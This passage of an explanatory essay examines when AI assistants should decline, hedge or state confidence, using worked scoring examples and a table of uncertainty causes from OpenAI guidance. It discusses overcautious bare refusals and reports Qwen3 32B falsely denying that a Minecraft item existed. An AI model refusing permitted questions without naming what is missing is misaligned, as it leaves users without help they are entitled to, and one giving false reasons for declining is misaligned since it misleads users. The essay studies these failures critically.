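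Declining could increase the number of errors people act on if it leads them to trust the remaining answers too much. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A wary user checks 90% of the answers, finds the errors among them and acts on the two wrong answers that remain. A more careful version declines 30 questions and gets five of the other 70 wrong. If the user now stops checking, they act on all five. With the new version, the user acts on fewer errors than before only if they still check more than 60% of its answers.

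The State Farm lawyer wrongly believed that an AI tool checked its own citations, an example of how trust in a safeguard can replace checking. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing how often the assistant is correct when it does answer. A user who knows that five in 70 answers are wrong can better decide what to check than one who knows only that the assistant sometimes declines.

### Declines that name what is missing

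Users who get a bare refusal don't know whether to rephrase the question, try another source or give up. OpenAI treats such refusals as mistakes in several of its examples from October 2025. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, "I can't answer that" is a violation, and so is guessing that the pill is ibuprofen. The model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine. If glare hides part of a printed page, the model should ask the user to move the page or read it aloud.

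OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty, and each calls for a different kind of help. For each cause, the table adds an example and a response more useful than a bare refusal.

| Cause of uncertainty | Example | More useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge or can't work out the answer | The MD5 hash of "gremlin" | Name a tool that can compute it |
| The information may be out of date | The population of Paraguay | Search for a current figure |
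| The request is unclear | The players on "the Giants" | Ask which team the user means |
| Nobody can know the answer | How history would have gone without a particular war | Explain that no definite answer exists |
| The answer depends on the future | The winner of next year's election | Describe the main possibilities |

Questions take up the user's time, so OpenAI doesn't want the model to ask about every ambiguity. Someone who asks for popular colleges in Rochester should get a list for Rochester, New York, with a note that the model can also cover another Rochester. The user can then correct the assumption if it is wrong. When another program will use the output, OpenAI says the model should normally proceed without asking, even if the request is somewhat unclear. A wrong assumption may then go unnoticed because no person is reading the response.

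A model has to notice what is missing before it can name it. In May 2026, Su and Cardie reported that language models could recognize ambiguous questions when asked about them, but rarely pointed out the ambiguity unprompted. This suggests that the models often fail to use an ability they have. A developer could have the model check each question for ambiguity in a separate step before answering, though this would take longer and might produce unnecessary clarifying questions.

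The reason a model gives for declining can also be false, as when Qwen3 32B denied that a new Minecraft item existed. A user who believed this would have stopped looking, whereas a plain "I don't know" would have left the question open. A system should therefore give a reason only when it has evidence for it, such as a search that returned nothing, and should describe that evidence instead of claiming that the answer doesn't exist.

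### Three choices or a stated confidence

A model that can answer, hedge or decline gives the user more information than one that can only answer or decline. But the same hedge can cover a wide range of confidence. OpenAI suggested "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" for any leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, which could include guesses with a 40% or a 75% chance of being right. It also told the model not to give its uncertainty as a percentage unless a user or developer asked for one.

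Stating confidence as a percentage would let each user apply their own threshold. Suppose a calibrated assistant receives 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 40 of them, 70% in another 40 and 30% in the last 20. A strict version answers only the first 40 and declines the rest. Another version answers everything and states its confidence in each answer. The table gives the average score for two users, one who loses 1 point for acting on a wrong answer and one who loses 9.

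| Loss from a wrong answer | Strict version | Stated confidence, user applies the right threshold | Stated confidence, user acts on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 52 | 44 |
| 9 | 20 | 20 | −180 |

The first user gains 16 points from the stated confidence, because answers with a 70% chance of being right are useful when mistakes do little harm. The second user gains nothing and loses heavily by ignoring the percentages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still followed some wrong answers that came with a warning, which is some reason for concern. The strict version protects users who ignore stated confidence and makes it easier for them to predict that an answer will be right.

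This depends on calibration. If only half of the answers marked 70% were right, the first user would gain nothing by acting on them, and the second would still be right to ignore them. Stated confidence therefore suits a general assistant whose users face very different stakes, provided tests show that its percentages are accurate. A website that gives drug doses has a narrower purpose and can set one strict threshold for everyone. It can also tell users why it has declined and whom to ask, without showing them a dose that is probably wrong.
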